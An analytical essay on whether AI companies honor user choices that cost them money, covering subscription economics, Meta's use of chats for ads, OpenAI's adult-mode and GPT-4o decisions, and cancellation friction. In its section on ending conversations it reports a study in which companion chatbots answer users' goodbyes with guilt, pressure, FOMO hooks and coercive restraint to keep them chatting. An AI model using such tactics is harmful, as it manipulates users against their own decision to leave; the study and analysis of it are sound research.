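# Do AI companies honor the user choices that cost them money?

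## What would it mean to honor user choice evenly?

When critics object to a chatbot feature, AI companies often reply that adults should decide for themselves whether to use it. The same companies also control the options that would cost them money, such as canceling a plan, moving old conversations to a competitor or keeping those conversations out of advertising. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that people "know what's valuable in their lives." That October, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to select the ads and posts they see. The only way to refuse was to stop using Meta AI, according to *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025).

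The contrast alone is weak evidence of a double standard. Zuckerberg was answering a question about AI friends and therapists, and Meta may have reasons for its advertising policy that are unrelated to whose judgment counts. To tell a double standard from an ordinary business decision, we need to define some terms and know roughly where the money comes from.

### Choices in pairs

An *appeal to user choice* is a public argument that a product feature or policy is justified because users should decide for themselves. Zuckerberg's remark counts because he gave it as a reason for not ruling out AI relationships in advance. Offering a menu of chatbot voices doesn't count, because it gives users a choice but is not a justification for a feature or policy.

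A *profitable choice* is a user's choice that is likely to raise the company's revenue, its retention (how many users it keeps over time) or its stock of usable data. An *unprofitable choice* is one that is likely to lower them. Revenue here means revenue after computing costs, which a choice can raise or lower because every chatbot answer costs money to produce.

A *matched pair* consists of a profitable choice and the unprofitable choice that most closely corresponds to it. An *asymmetry* is a difference in how a company justifies or honors the two. Pairing choices helps test a company's justifications. For example, signing up and canceling involve the same account, payment card and engineers, so a company that can start a subscription in two taps can hardly claim that canceling one is technically difficult.

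| Profitable choice | Unprofitable choice | What the company stands to lose | What could blur or reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing | Canceling | The fee and later renewals | The subscriber's computing costs more than the fee |
| Importing data from another service | Exporting data to another service | The user's reason to stay | Many people export a backup and stay |
| Accepting personalized ads | Refusing them | Better-matched ads, for which advertisers pay more | The refusal keeps a wary user who would otherwise leave |
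| Letting the assistant build a memory | Erasing the memory | Usable data, and answers that a rival cannot match | The user starts afresh and uses the assistant more |
| Carrying on a conversation | Ending it | Ad views and habit | On a flat fee, each further answer is a cost |

*Personalization* here means using data about a user to shape answers, recommendations or advertisements. *Memory* is a narrower term for information from earlier conversations that an assistant stores and uses in later ones. Many of the unprofitable choices are *opt-outs*, controls that stop a practice that is on by default.

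### Where the money comes from

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* noted that in February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or 5.6%. Advertising is the most direct way to make money from the rest. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a plan to put ads on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the company's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion just after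 Cyber Monday, a seasonal peak.

Data makes money less directly. Companies can use conversations to judge which ads a person may respond to and to train later models. Zuckerberg described to Patel a "data flywheel," in which assistants learn what people care about as people learn to use them. He also pointed out that an assistant can refer back to a conversation from two years ago only if it was around then. A new company cannot buy that history, but users could hand it over if they had a good export tool.

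Retention matters because it multiplies everything else. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, query by query, whether to show a non-paying user an ad. Write *k* for the computing cost of an answer, *R* for the expected ad revenue if the user engages with the answer, and *P* for the probability that the user does. The company's immediate return is then:

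- *P* × *R* − *k* for a free answer with an ad
- −*k* for a free answer without one
- *p* − *k*ₛ per period for a subscriber, where *p* is the price and *k*ₛ the cost of serving that subscriber.

An ad-free answer to a non-paying user loses money in that exchange but pays off later. In the model, good experiences without ads make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive some of them away. The best policy is therefore to show an ad only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-run value of leaving it out. With competition, the best policy shows fewer ads because annoyed users can switch to a competitor.

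In the same model, a subscriber who never leaves is worth (*p* − *k*ₛ) / (1 − *β*) to the company, where *β* is the weight it gives to next period's money relative to this period's. If the subscriber brings in $10 a month after computing costs and *β* is 0.99, that is $1,000. Real subscribers do leave, so the figure is too high, but it shows why a company might try harder to prevent a cancellation than one month's fee would justify.

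### When the sign changes

A company can gain money when a subscriber cancels and moves to a free, ad-funded plan. In an invented example, an answer costs one cent to produce, an ad beside it brings in one and a half cents on average, and a subscription costs $20 a month. A light user who asks for 300 answers a month earns the company $17 as a subscriber and $1.50 on the ad-funded plan. A heavy user who asks for 3,000 loses the company $10 as a subscriber and earns it $15 on the ad-funded plan. Switching from the paid plan to the free one therefore leaves the company $15.50 a month worse off if the user is light and $25 better off if the user is heavy.

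There is some evidence that heavy users exist. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said the company was losing money on its most expensive consumer plan because people used it more than expected, according to *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding jobs on subscription plans to see how much use they would yield. A $200 ChatGPT plan yielded up to $14,000 worth at API prices, the rates developers pay when they buy by the unit, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026). That figure is a ceiling, because a subscriber would have to use the plan to its full potential to reach it, as the headline of TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) acknowledges. API prices are also what OpenAI charges, which may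 be well above what the computing costs it.

The other half of the example, an ad-funded plan that earns as much as a subscription, is still far from typical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in October 2026. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, ads bring in about $2.50 a year per user, while a $20-a-month subscriber brings in $240. Many of those 1.2 billion users see no ads, so the average for those who do must be higher, but it would have to be nearly a hundred times higher to match a subscription. An ordinary subscriber's move to the free plan is therefore unprofitable for the company, though this is less certain for the heaviest users.

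Even when heavy users leave, the company's saving depends on what happens to the computing they no longer use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed to the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, filed before its share sale, which shows that the company has committed to billions of dollars of cloud computing while its customers can leave at any time. A heavy user's departure saves a company almost nothing if it has already paid for the capacity and has no other buyer for it, but if capacity is short, the company can sell the freed computing to someone else.

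### A rule for assigning the sign

Whether a choice makes or loses a company money can depend on the user, the plan and the date, so an assessor should specify all three before calling the choice unprofitable. A workable rule has four steps.

1. Name the product, the plan and the date, and take the typical user who makes this choice, leaving extreme cases aside.
2. Compare the choice with what that user would otherwise have done over the following year.
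3. Ask separately whether the choice raises or lowers net revenue, retention and usable data.
4. Call it profitable if at least one of these rises and none falls, and unprofitable if at least one falls and none rises. If they pull in different directions, leave it unassigned unless published figures show that one clearly outweighs the others.

The assessor has to decide whether a choice costs the company money before looking at how the company treats that choice. Otherwise the assessor could reason in a circle, inferring from a hard-to-find cancel button that canceling is unprofitable for the company, and then concluding that the company hides the button for money.

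A choice can cost a company money even when offering it is profitable. Easy cancellation may well attract customers who would not have signed up otherwise, which would make the policy profitable even though each cancellation loses money. Something similar may be true of personalization. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization once ads arrived. A company that let those people refuse ad targeting might keep their trust, and therefore their data for other uses.

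Under the rule, refusing to let chats steer advertising on Meta's apps counts as unprofitable, because the company loses a signal it has said it wants and nothing obvious offsets the loss. Canceling a $20 plan is unprofitable too. Canceling a $200 plan can't be classified without figures on use. The same is true of a choice OpenAI offered when it launched ads in February 2026. As Ji and colleagues describe it, people on the free tier could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI lost ad revenue but saved on computing, and perhaps nudged some people toward a paid plan. Upgrading, the other way to avoid ads, is a profitable choice for most users, so whether refusing ads is profitable for the company can depend on how the user does it.

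### Three levels of honoring a choice

A company honors a user's choice when it offers the option, makes it easy to take, and carries it out in full without penalty or pressure. In practice, it can do one of these well and fail at another.

Companies sometimes offer a related option in place of the one an assessor is looking for. In a section of its announcement headed "You're in Control," Meta pointed users to tools for adjusting the ads and posts they see and said it would keep certain sensitive topics, such as health and religion, out of ad targeting. Those controls are real, but none of them stops Meta from using chats for ads, so an assessor checking for that option should record it as missing.

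A choice is easy when it involves little *friction*, meaning the steps, time, waiting and attention it requires of the user. An interface that steers people away from a choice they would otherwise make is a *dark pattern*. A company can honor choices evenly even if some take more clicks than others, as long as the reason for the extra friction would still hold if the choice made the company money instead of costing it money. An identity check before exporting years of private conversations meets this test, because the request might come from a thief and importing conversations carries no comparable risk. A compulsory chat with a "retention specialist" before canceling fails it, unless the company also requires new subscribers to discuss whether they need the product.

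Carrying out a choice in full is the hardest level to check from outside. A user who erases an assistant's memory expects the erased facts to stop shaping its answers, not just to disappear from a list on the screen. This level also covers penalties, which are easy to confuse with the natural consequences of a choice. An assistant without memory will naturally forget the user's name, but if switching off memory also disabled file uploads, that would be a penalty. OpenAI's trade of fewer messages for no ads falls somewhere between the two, and deciding where would require knowing how many messages the ads paid for.

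Economic theory gives some reason to watch this level closely. Ji and colleagues model a monopoly that sells several plans. They find that when it offers plans with some ads alongside an ad-free one, it gives these middle plans lower quality than it would if it earned money only from subscriptions. This makes premium customers less willing to switch to them, so the company can charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it. AI companies have competitors, which should limit this effect, but the result describes how a company could keep an option easy to choose while making it worth less to the people who might choose it.

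### What companies say and what they do

A company can be uneven in its justifications or in its treatment of users. Its justifications are unequal if it invokes the user's right to decide when defending the profitable choice in a pair but not for the unprofitable one, where it may cite simplicity or safety instead, or say nothing. Its treatment is unequal if it offers one choice more readily, makes it easier, or carries it out more fully.

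Either can occur without the other. Suppose a companion app defends its romantic characters as a matter for adults to decide, says nothing about cancellation, and lets people cancel in two taps. Its rhetoric is lopsided, but its users have lost nothing. A second app buries its cancel button and has only advertised itself as fun. It treats its customers badly, and a consumer protection agency might investigate, but it is not applying a principle unevenly, because it never claimed one. The charge of a double standard requires both an appeal to user choice and worse treatment of a choice that the appeal covers.

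Most of the argument will be about how much an appeal to user choice covers. A company could say it only ever meant that people are free to use the product or leave it alone. On that reading Meta is consistent, since anyone may have an AI friend or decline one, and advertising is part of the package that makes the service free. But Zuckerberg's claim went further. He told Patel that when people find something valuable and an observer thinks it is bad for them, the people are right most of the time. That is a claim about users' judgment, and if their judgment is good enough to settle whether an artificial friend improves their lives, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for the simpler matter of whether that friend's transcripts may be used to sell hiking boots. Meta could answer that it doubts nobody's judgment and merely declines to give the service away without the ad targeting that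 helps pay for it. That is a respectable commercial reason, but by giving it Meta would concede that it stops deferring to users when doing so would cost it money.

Other companies have made more explicit commitments. In its advertising principles, OpenAI promised that users could turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads in ChatGPT. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue. These promises expressly cover choices that cost the company money, so OpenAI cannot reply that its principle was never meant to apply to them. Any uneven treatment of user choices will have to be found in how the controls work.

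## When have AI companies defended a product by appeal to user choice?

On September 16, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, an essay about what the company does when those three principles conflict. He appealed to user choice with a phrase that OpenAI's staff used among themselves, "Treat our adult users like adults" (Altman, 2025). He wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should if an adult asks, and that it should not give instructions for suicide but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He limited this freedom to uses that don't cause harm or reduce someone else's freedom, and he put safety first for teenagers.

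### Altman on erotica and friendly chatbots

A month later, Altman applied the phrase to two features. He announced on X on October 14 that a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend or use a ton of emoji for users who wanted that, and that "verified adults" could have erotica from December. He said OpenAI could now safely loosen most of the rules it had tightened over the summer out of concern for users' mental health. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing." Usage-maxxing means designing a product to get as much use out of people as possible. In a separate post, Altman said users would not get erotica unless they asked for it, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025).

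Two months earlier, the video journalist Cleo Abram had asked Altman for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. After a five-second pause, he answered that "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. Abram said an avatar like that would probably get people to spend more time in the app, and Altman agreed that apparently it does. Allowing erotic stories differs from offering an animated character, so the two statements can both be sincere. But the August remark shows that Altman thought sexual features could make money before he defended one on other grounds. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) also noted that the October plan could help OpenAI sign up paying subscribers.

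Critics responded within a day. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT because they would not trust its age checks. Altman replied on October 15 that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to society's treatment of R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He made exceptions for content that harms others and for users in a mental health crisis, according to Futurism.

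Altman gave his fullest defense on October 17 in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He qualified the principle, saying it really means "treat adults of sound mind like adults." He had expected the announcement to be uncontroversial, and concluded that people believe in freedom of expression less than they say, because they trust themselves with it but distrust everyone else. Later in the interview, he worried that a model the whole world talks to could change people's beliefs without anyone intending it, and he recalled a warning never to assume that propaganda doesn't work on you. This worry is about people of sound mind, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies on their judgment.

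### Zuckerberg on AI friends

Zuckerberg made his remark about people knowing what is valuable in their lives after Patel asked how to keep relationships with AI healthy. He said companies should keep asking that question, but that ruling things out in advance often destroys value. He added that people who disapprove of an activity have usually failed to understand what others get from it. His main example was loneliness. He said, from memory, that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He doubted that AI friends would replace human ones, because in-person contact is better when people can get it, and he expected the stigma of having AI friends to fade.

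Patel called himself fairly libertarian about such things but doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend there. He also described a Meta demonstration in which short videos scrolled at the edge of his vision while he sat at a breakfast table. He feared that people would end up "reward-hacked," with technology exploiting their impulses without serving their interests. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. He said the videos were only there to show multitasking and that people wouldn't much like glasses that competed for their attention all day.

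So Zuckerberg relies on users to reject a harmful product, which works only if they can. When leaving is hard or a setting is missing, continued use is weak evidence of what people value. He told Patel that Meta judges its AI partly by users' "revealed preferences," the preferences their behavior implies. But continued use of Meta AI shows only that people prefer the whole package, including ad targeting, to going without it.

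### Character.AI and the right to listen

Character.AI is a companion app where people talk to chatbots based on celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters. In early 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, and its lawyers argued that the relief Garcia sought would violate "the public's right to receive protected speech," according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). The National Constitution Center reported that a later brief said listeners have this right whatever the source of the speech. According to the think tank AEI, the case involved other users' rights because Garcia was seeking an order that would fundamentally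 change how the chatbots work.

This argument claims that a court may not take away speech that people want to hear, even if hearing it is bad for them. According to the law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, relying on listeners' rights also gave the company a tactical advantage, because it could avoid saying whether it was the publisher of the chatbot's words, and admitting that it was might hurt it in a defamation case. Goldman was otherwise sympathetic to the defense, but he was extremely uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive content when the listener had allegedly been addicted to it and used it for self-harm. Garcia's side replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker and that nobody in the case claimed the words as their own, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

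On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, the Free Speech Center reported. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, so most of the lawsuit could go ahead. The headline in Courthouse News overstates the ruling, because Conway left that question open. Goldman thought it obvious that words strung together are speech and expected the company to try again later in the case. But in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this and similar suits (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

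Conway also distinguished the ideas a chatbot expresses from defects in the app around it, such as missing age checks, and allowed product liability claims only over the defects. On that view, a right to receive speech might protect a character's declarations of love but not a badly designed exit. Goldman rejects the distinction because he regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression. He cited an Illinois ruling about the gaming platform Roblox. The court treated "addictive" as a synonym for "engaging" and said that free-speech protection should be strongest when expression has an impact. That argument defends engaging design much more directly than Altman or Zuckerberg did, as both men denied that they were out to capture people's attention.

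Replika and Elon Musk's xAI compete in the market for AI companions. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a companion mode whose characters include a highly sexualized anime persona called Ani (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). A charge of double standards against either company would have to start from something it said in defense of its product, because selling a companion is not in itself an appeal to user choice.

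| Date | Speaker | Words | Feature defended | What else the words could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Character.AI's lawyers | "right to receive protected speech" | Companion chatbots | Other chatbot output, but not data or billing |
| 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | "they're right and you're wrong" | AI friends and therapists | Anything a user finds valuable |
| September 16, 2025 | Sam Altman | "Treat our adult users like adults" | Flirtation and dark fiction | Any use within broad safety limits |
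| October 14, 2025 | Sam Altman | "only if you want it" | Friend-like personality | Other changes to the chatbot's manner |
| October 15, 2025 | Sam Altman | "use AI in the ways that they want" | Erotica | Using AI without memory or personalized ads |

### The case for letting users decide

These statements rest on three arguments, each stronger than its critics tend to allow. The first is that adults differ. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that a friendly chatbot could help some socially ostracized or neurodivergent people practice their social skills (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A rule written for the most fragile users takes that benefit away from everyone else. Altman gave Cowen offhand estimates that more than 99% of adults are fine with the role-playing OpenAI had restricted, and that a few hundredths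 of a percent are close to losing their grip on reality. By his account, a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week, so even 0.03% would be about 240,000 people. That is enough to justify precautions, though not necessarily the same ones for every adult.

Another argument is that outsiders misjudge what helps. Someone who disapproves of an AI friend tends to compare it with a human friend, while the user may be comparing it with an evening alone. The user knows more about the alternatives and has to live with the result. Patel's TikTok example shows the limit of this argument, since people can be well informed and still regret what they do. But regret is a reason to make a product easier to stop using, and a company that trusts users' judgment shouldn't object to that.

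Altman argued that companies should not police morals. When one company serves hundreds of millions of people, its content rules work somewhat like laws that nobody voted for. A critic could reply that declining to build something isn't policing, just as a film studio that makes only children's films censors nobody, and that people who want erotic chatbots can find them elsewhere. This reply is weaker for a general assistant, because people already use it for writing and private conversation, and it has to refuse particular requests.

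Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said she worried more about AI romance than about AI erotica because a romance could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company," 404 Media reported. Her concern is about the company's power over people who have grown attached to its product, rather than moral disapproval. The company therefore can't answer it by disclaiming moral authority, but it could answer it by making it easy for users to end the attachment.

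### Adult mode

OpenAI's delay in releasing erotica suggests that its appeal to user choice was not only a cover for profit. It missed its December 2025 release date and then a second one in the first quarter of 2026. In late January OpenAI said it was still making progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

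OpenAI retreated for several reasons. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the work served OpenAI's mission. The company's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature, and its age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Next Web gave the error rate as about 10%. At The Decoder's figure of 100 million underage users a week, a 12% error rate would give 12 million children access to erotica. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

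The Next Web reported that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on adult mode, a product with "relatively small upside." If they were right, dropping it was the profitable decision, or at least cost the company little. The episode therefore counts against the idea that OpenAI will release anything that increases usage, but it doesn't show that the company gave up much money for safety.

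OpenAI set aside its appeal to user choice once the erotica feature became legally risky. How far it went back on its word depends on which of its reasons for holding the feature back we consider. The concern that children might get access is consistent with Altman's September essay, in which he put teenagers' safety ahead of freedom. But OpenAI could have limited erotica to people who showed ID, and Altman had already written in the essay that asking for ID in some cases was worth the loss of privacy for adults.

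OpenAI said publicly that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also reported. That reason is harder to reconcile with what Altman had said, because it extends to what adults might do to themselves. Waiting for evidence may well be wise, but it means the company is deciding for adults of sound mind, which Altman had said in October it would avoid.

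### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a 2024 model that many users found unusually warm and critics found too eager to please. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users said they had lost a friend or a partner, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to Nolan's 2025 article. Within days, Altman restored the model for paying customers and said the company would watch how many people used it. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did so despite more protests.

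OpenAI said that newer models offered similar warmth, along with settings for tone and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 900 million weekly users, the figure would be 900,000. Either way, the percentage understates demand, because most ChatGPT users had no access to GPT-4o. Among the 50 million consumers who paid, the share would be between 0.2% and 1.8%.

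A company trying to maximize engagement would try hardest to keep users like these, who paid, came back daily and, in many cases, were emotionally attached. But OpenAI could afford to lose them. If 100,000 subscribers on a $20 plan had all canceled, it would have lost $24 million a year in fees but saved the cost of maintaining an old model. We can't tell from these figures whether keeping GPT-4o would have made or lost money.

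Safety may have played a part too. The newer models had more guardrails against the kind of relationships that GPT-4o's admirers had formed with it, and OpenAI, which faced lawsuits over users' deaths, had an obvious motive to move people to them. But its announcement gave no safety or legal reason, and the company kept selling developers access to GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some users used that access to build their own versions.

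OpenAI could fairly say that giving people the freedom to use a product never meant promising to keep making it. No company can maintain every old model forever, and two weeks' notice was better than the abrupt removal in August. Still, the petitioners had called GPT-4o irreplaceable, and OpenAI decided that its replacements were good enough. By Zuckerberg's rule of thumb, the users were probably right. The same announcement promised an adult version of ChatGPT that would expand "user choice and freedom." In practice, OpenAI was offering people more freedom within its products while still deciding which products to supply. It had named GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the models that GPT-4o's admirers had helped to shape, and it retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

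## How hard is it to leave?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users wanted to keep using it. More often, the user wants to stop and the company would prefer that they stay. Zuckerberg's defense of AI friends assumes that leaving is easy. Leaving can mean ending a conversation, canceling a subscription or deleting an account.

### Ending a conversation

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that between 11% and 20% of companion app users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, the figure passed 50% after long conversations. De Freitas pointed out that a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is about to go, and that a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to act on it.

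To see how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had a GPT model write the user's side of a short chat and, after four exchanges, sent a message saying that the user was about to leave. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. The replies came from real commercial products, but the user was simulated and had no history with the chatbot, so the audit can't show how the apps treat long-term users.

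The researchers found six tactics. They then tested five of them in experiments, which supplied the last two columns of this table.

| Reply to a goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages the user then sent (average) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
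| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two tactics.

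Published figures for how common these replies are differ. An early version of the study put the share at 43%, and the latest puts it at 37%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The sixth, Flourish, is built for mental health and wellness and produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the share to 31%. Some accounts of the study mention six apps and others five, as Karpas (2026) does in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, depending on whether they count Flourish. The differences between apps matter more than the average. PolyBuzz produced manipulative replies 59% of the time and Talkie 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai.

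The experiments involved more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral one or one of the five manipulative ones. They could then click a button to end the chat or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

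The most widely repeated finding is that manipulation raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14-fold. That figure is for one tactic, fear of missing out, and one measure, the number of messages. The baseline was also very low, since most people who got a neutral goodbye simply left. Jessie's promise of "one more thing" raised the average from about a quarter of a message to between three and four, and the time people stayed from 16 seconds to 98. A minute and a half is little time to lose in one evening, but someone who uses a companion daily says goodbye several hundred times a year.

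To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked participants how they had felt on reading the reply and tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of replies that appealed to fear of missing out. Anger was associated with extra messages under every tactic but not with extra time, so people may have sent an angry reply and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it, in some cases offering to come back later.

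Zuckerberg has said that Meta judges its AI partly by revealed preferences, and Jessie's "one more thing" would look like a large success in a usage log. But a second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, found that people enjoyed that reply only about as much as a neutral one. It also found that the trick worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an emotional bond. A chatbot tuned for time spent or messages sent would learn to use the trick, and the company could go on believing that it was giving people what they wanted.

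The tactics can also hurt the company. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to quit it, to warn others about it and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Neediness and restraint did badly on all three measures. Fear of missing out, which had held people longest, did no measurable harm. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest that they can detect some of it, since participants rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the company. An April 2026 summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that people who sense a manipulative motive become less curious, which gives some hope that warnings would help. All these ratings are stated intentions about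 an invented app, so they don't show whether real users would quit.

### Design or accident

The study shows how the chatbots behave, but not that anyone at the five companies intended this behavior. The researchers leave open whether it comes from the companies' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from an unnoticed side effect of training.

The companies quite possibly didn't intend their characters to resist goodbyes. Language models learn from human writing, in which friends and lovers often protest at partings. On Character.AI, users also create the characters, and the researchers chose popular ones to study, as they did on PolyBuzz and Talkie. A character may grab the user's arm to stop them leaving because another user wrote it to be jealous and thousands of people liked it. A company could even defend this as respecting user choice, since people came for the drama.

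Flourish, the main evidence on the other side, shows that a company can build a companion that lets users leave. The gap between its 0% and PolyBuzz's 59% is too wide to attribute to something all language models do. But the two apps also differ in purpose, audience and presumably their instructions to the model, so the comparison can't separate intent from those differences. The financial motive is uncertain too, because De Freitas's remark about temptation concerned apps that earn money from engagement, and a flat-fee plan doesn't.

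A reply that begs the user to stay is pressure whether or not anyone intended it, though, so we can judge whether a company honors the choice to stop talking without knowing its intent. Intent does matter for the further charge of hypocrisy. Since the study appeared in 2025, any of these companies could have repeated the test on its own product in an afternoon. A company that found the behavior and left it alone would have chosen to keep it, even if it began by accident.

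Lawmakers have mostly focused on issues other than how hard it is to leave a chatbot. Karpas reports that in two years they introduced hundreds of chatbot safety bills across nearly every state, most of which would require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Participants in De Freitas's experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, and many were still gentle about saying goodbye.

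### Canceling a subscription

Researchers can measure cancellation more cleanly than farewells because they can compare it with signing up. They call a service that is easy to join and hard to leave a roach motel, after the insect trap. The most useful study is about newspapers and predates most AI subscriptions. For *Staying at the Roach Motel*, Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2024) invented five customers: one German, one Dutch, one English, one Texan and one Californian. In January and February 2023, the researchers used these identities to take out 67 subscriptions on 34 news sites and then cancel them all. They gave each customer a virtual credit card and an internet connection that appeared to come from the customer's location, recorded the screen, and counted the clicks that led to a next step.

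| Customer, on news sites in their own country | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| German | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| English | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Texan | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Californian | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Canceling took more clicks everywhere, but only one to three more. The difference is small partly because clicks are a poor measure of difficulty, as Sheil and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't count clicks on exit surveys, which most American sites made compulsory. They also had no clicks to count when a customer had to cancel by phone. The Texas average therefore omits the worst case there, *The Wall Street Journal*, which made the customer in Texas call.

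The study's best evidence about motive comes from the same newspaper. The Californian could cancel *The Wall Street Journal* online in five clicks. California required companies to offer online cancellation to anyone who had subscribed online, and Texas had no such law. The newspaper had therefore built an online cancellation process and chose not to show it to Texans. Amazon did much the same with Prime, its shipping and video subscription. After complaints from consumer groups, it let Europeans cancel in two clicks from July 2022, while Americans, according to a federal complaint, needed at least six clicks until April 2023. Neither company can claim that an easier process was too hard to build, though a company may have other, more innocent reasons for making it harder to cancel.

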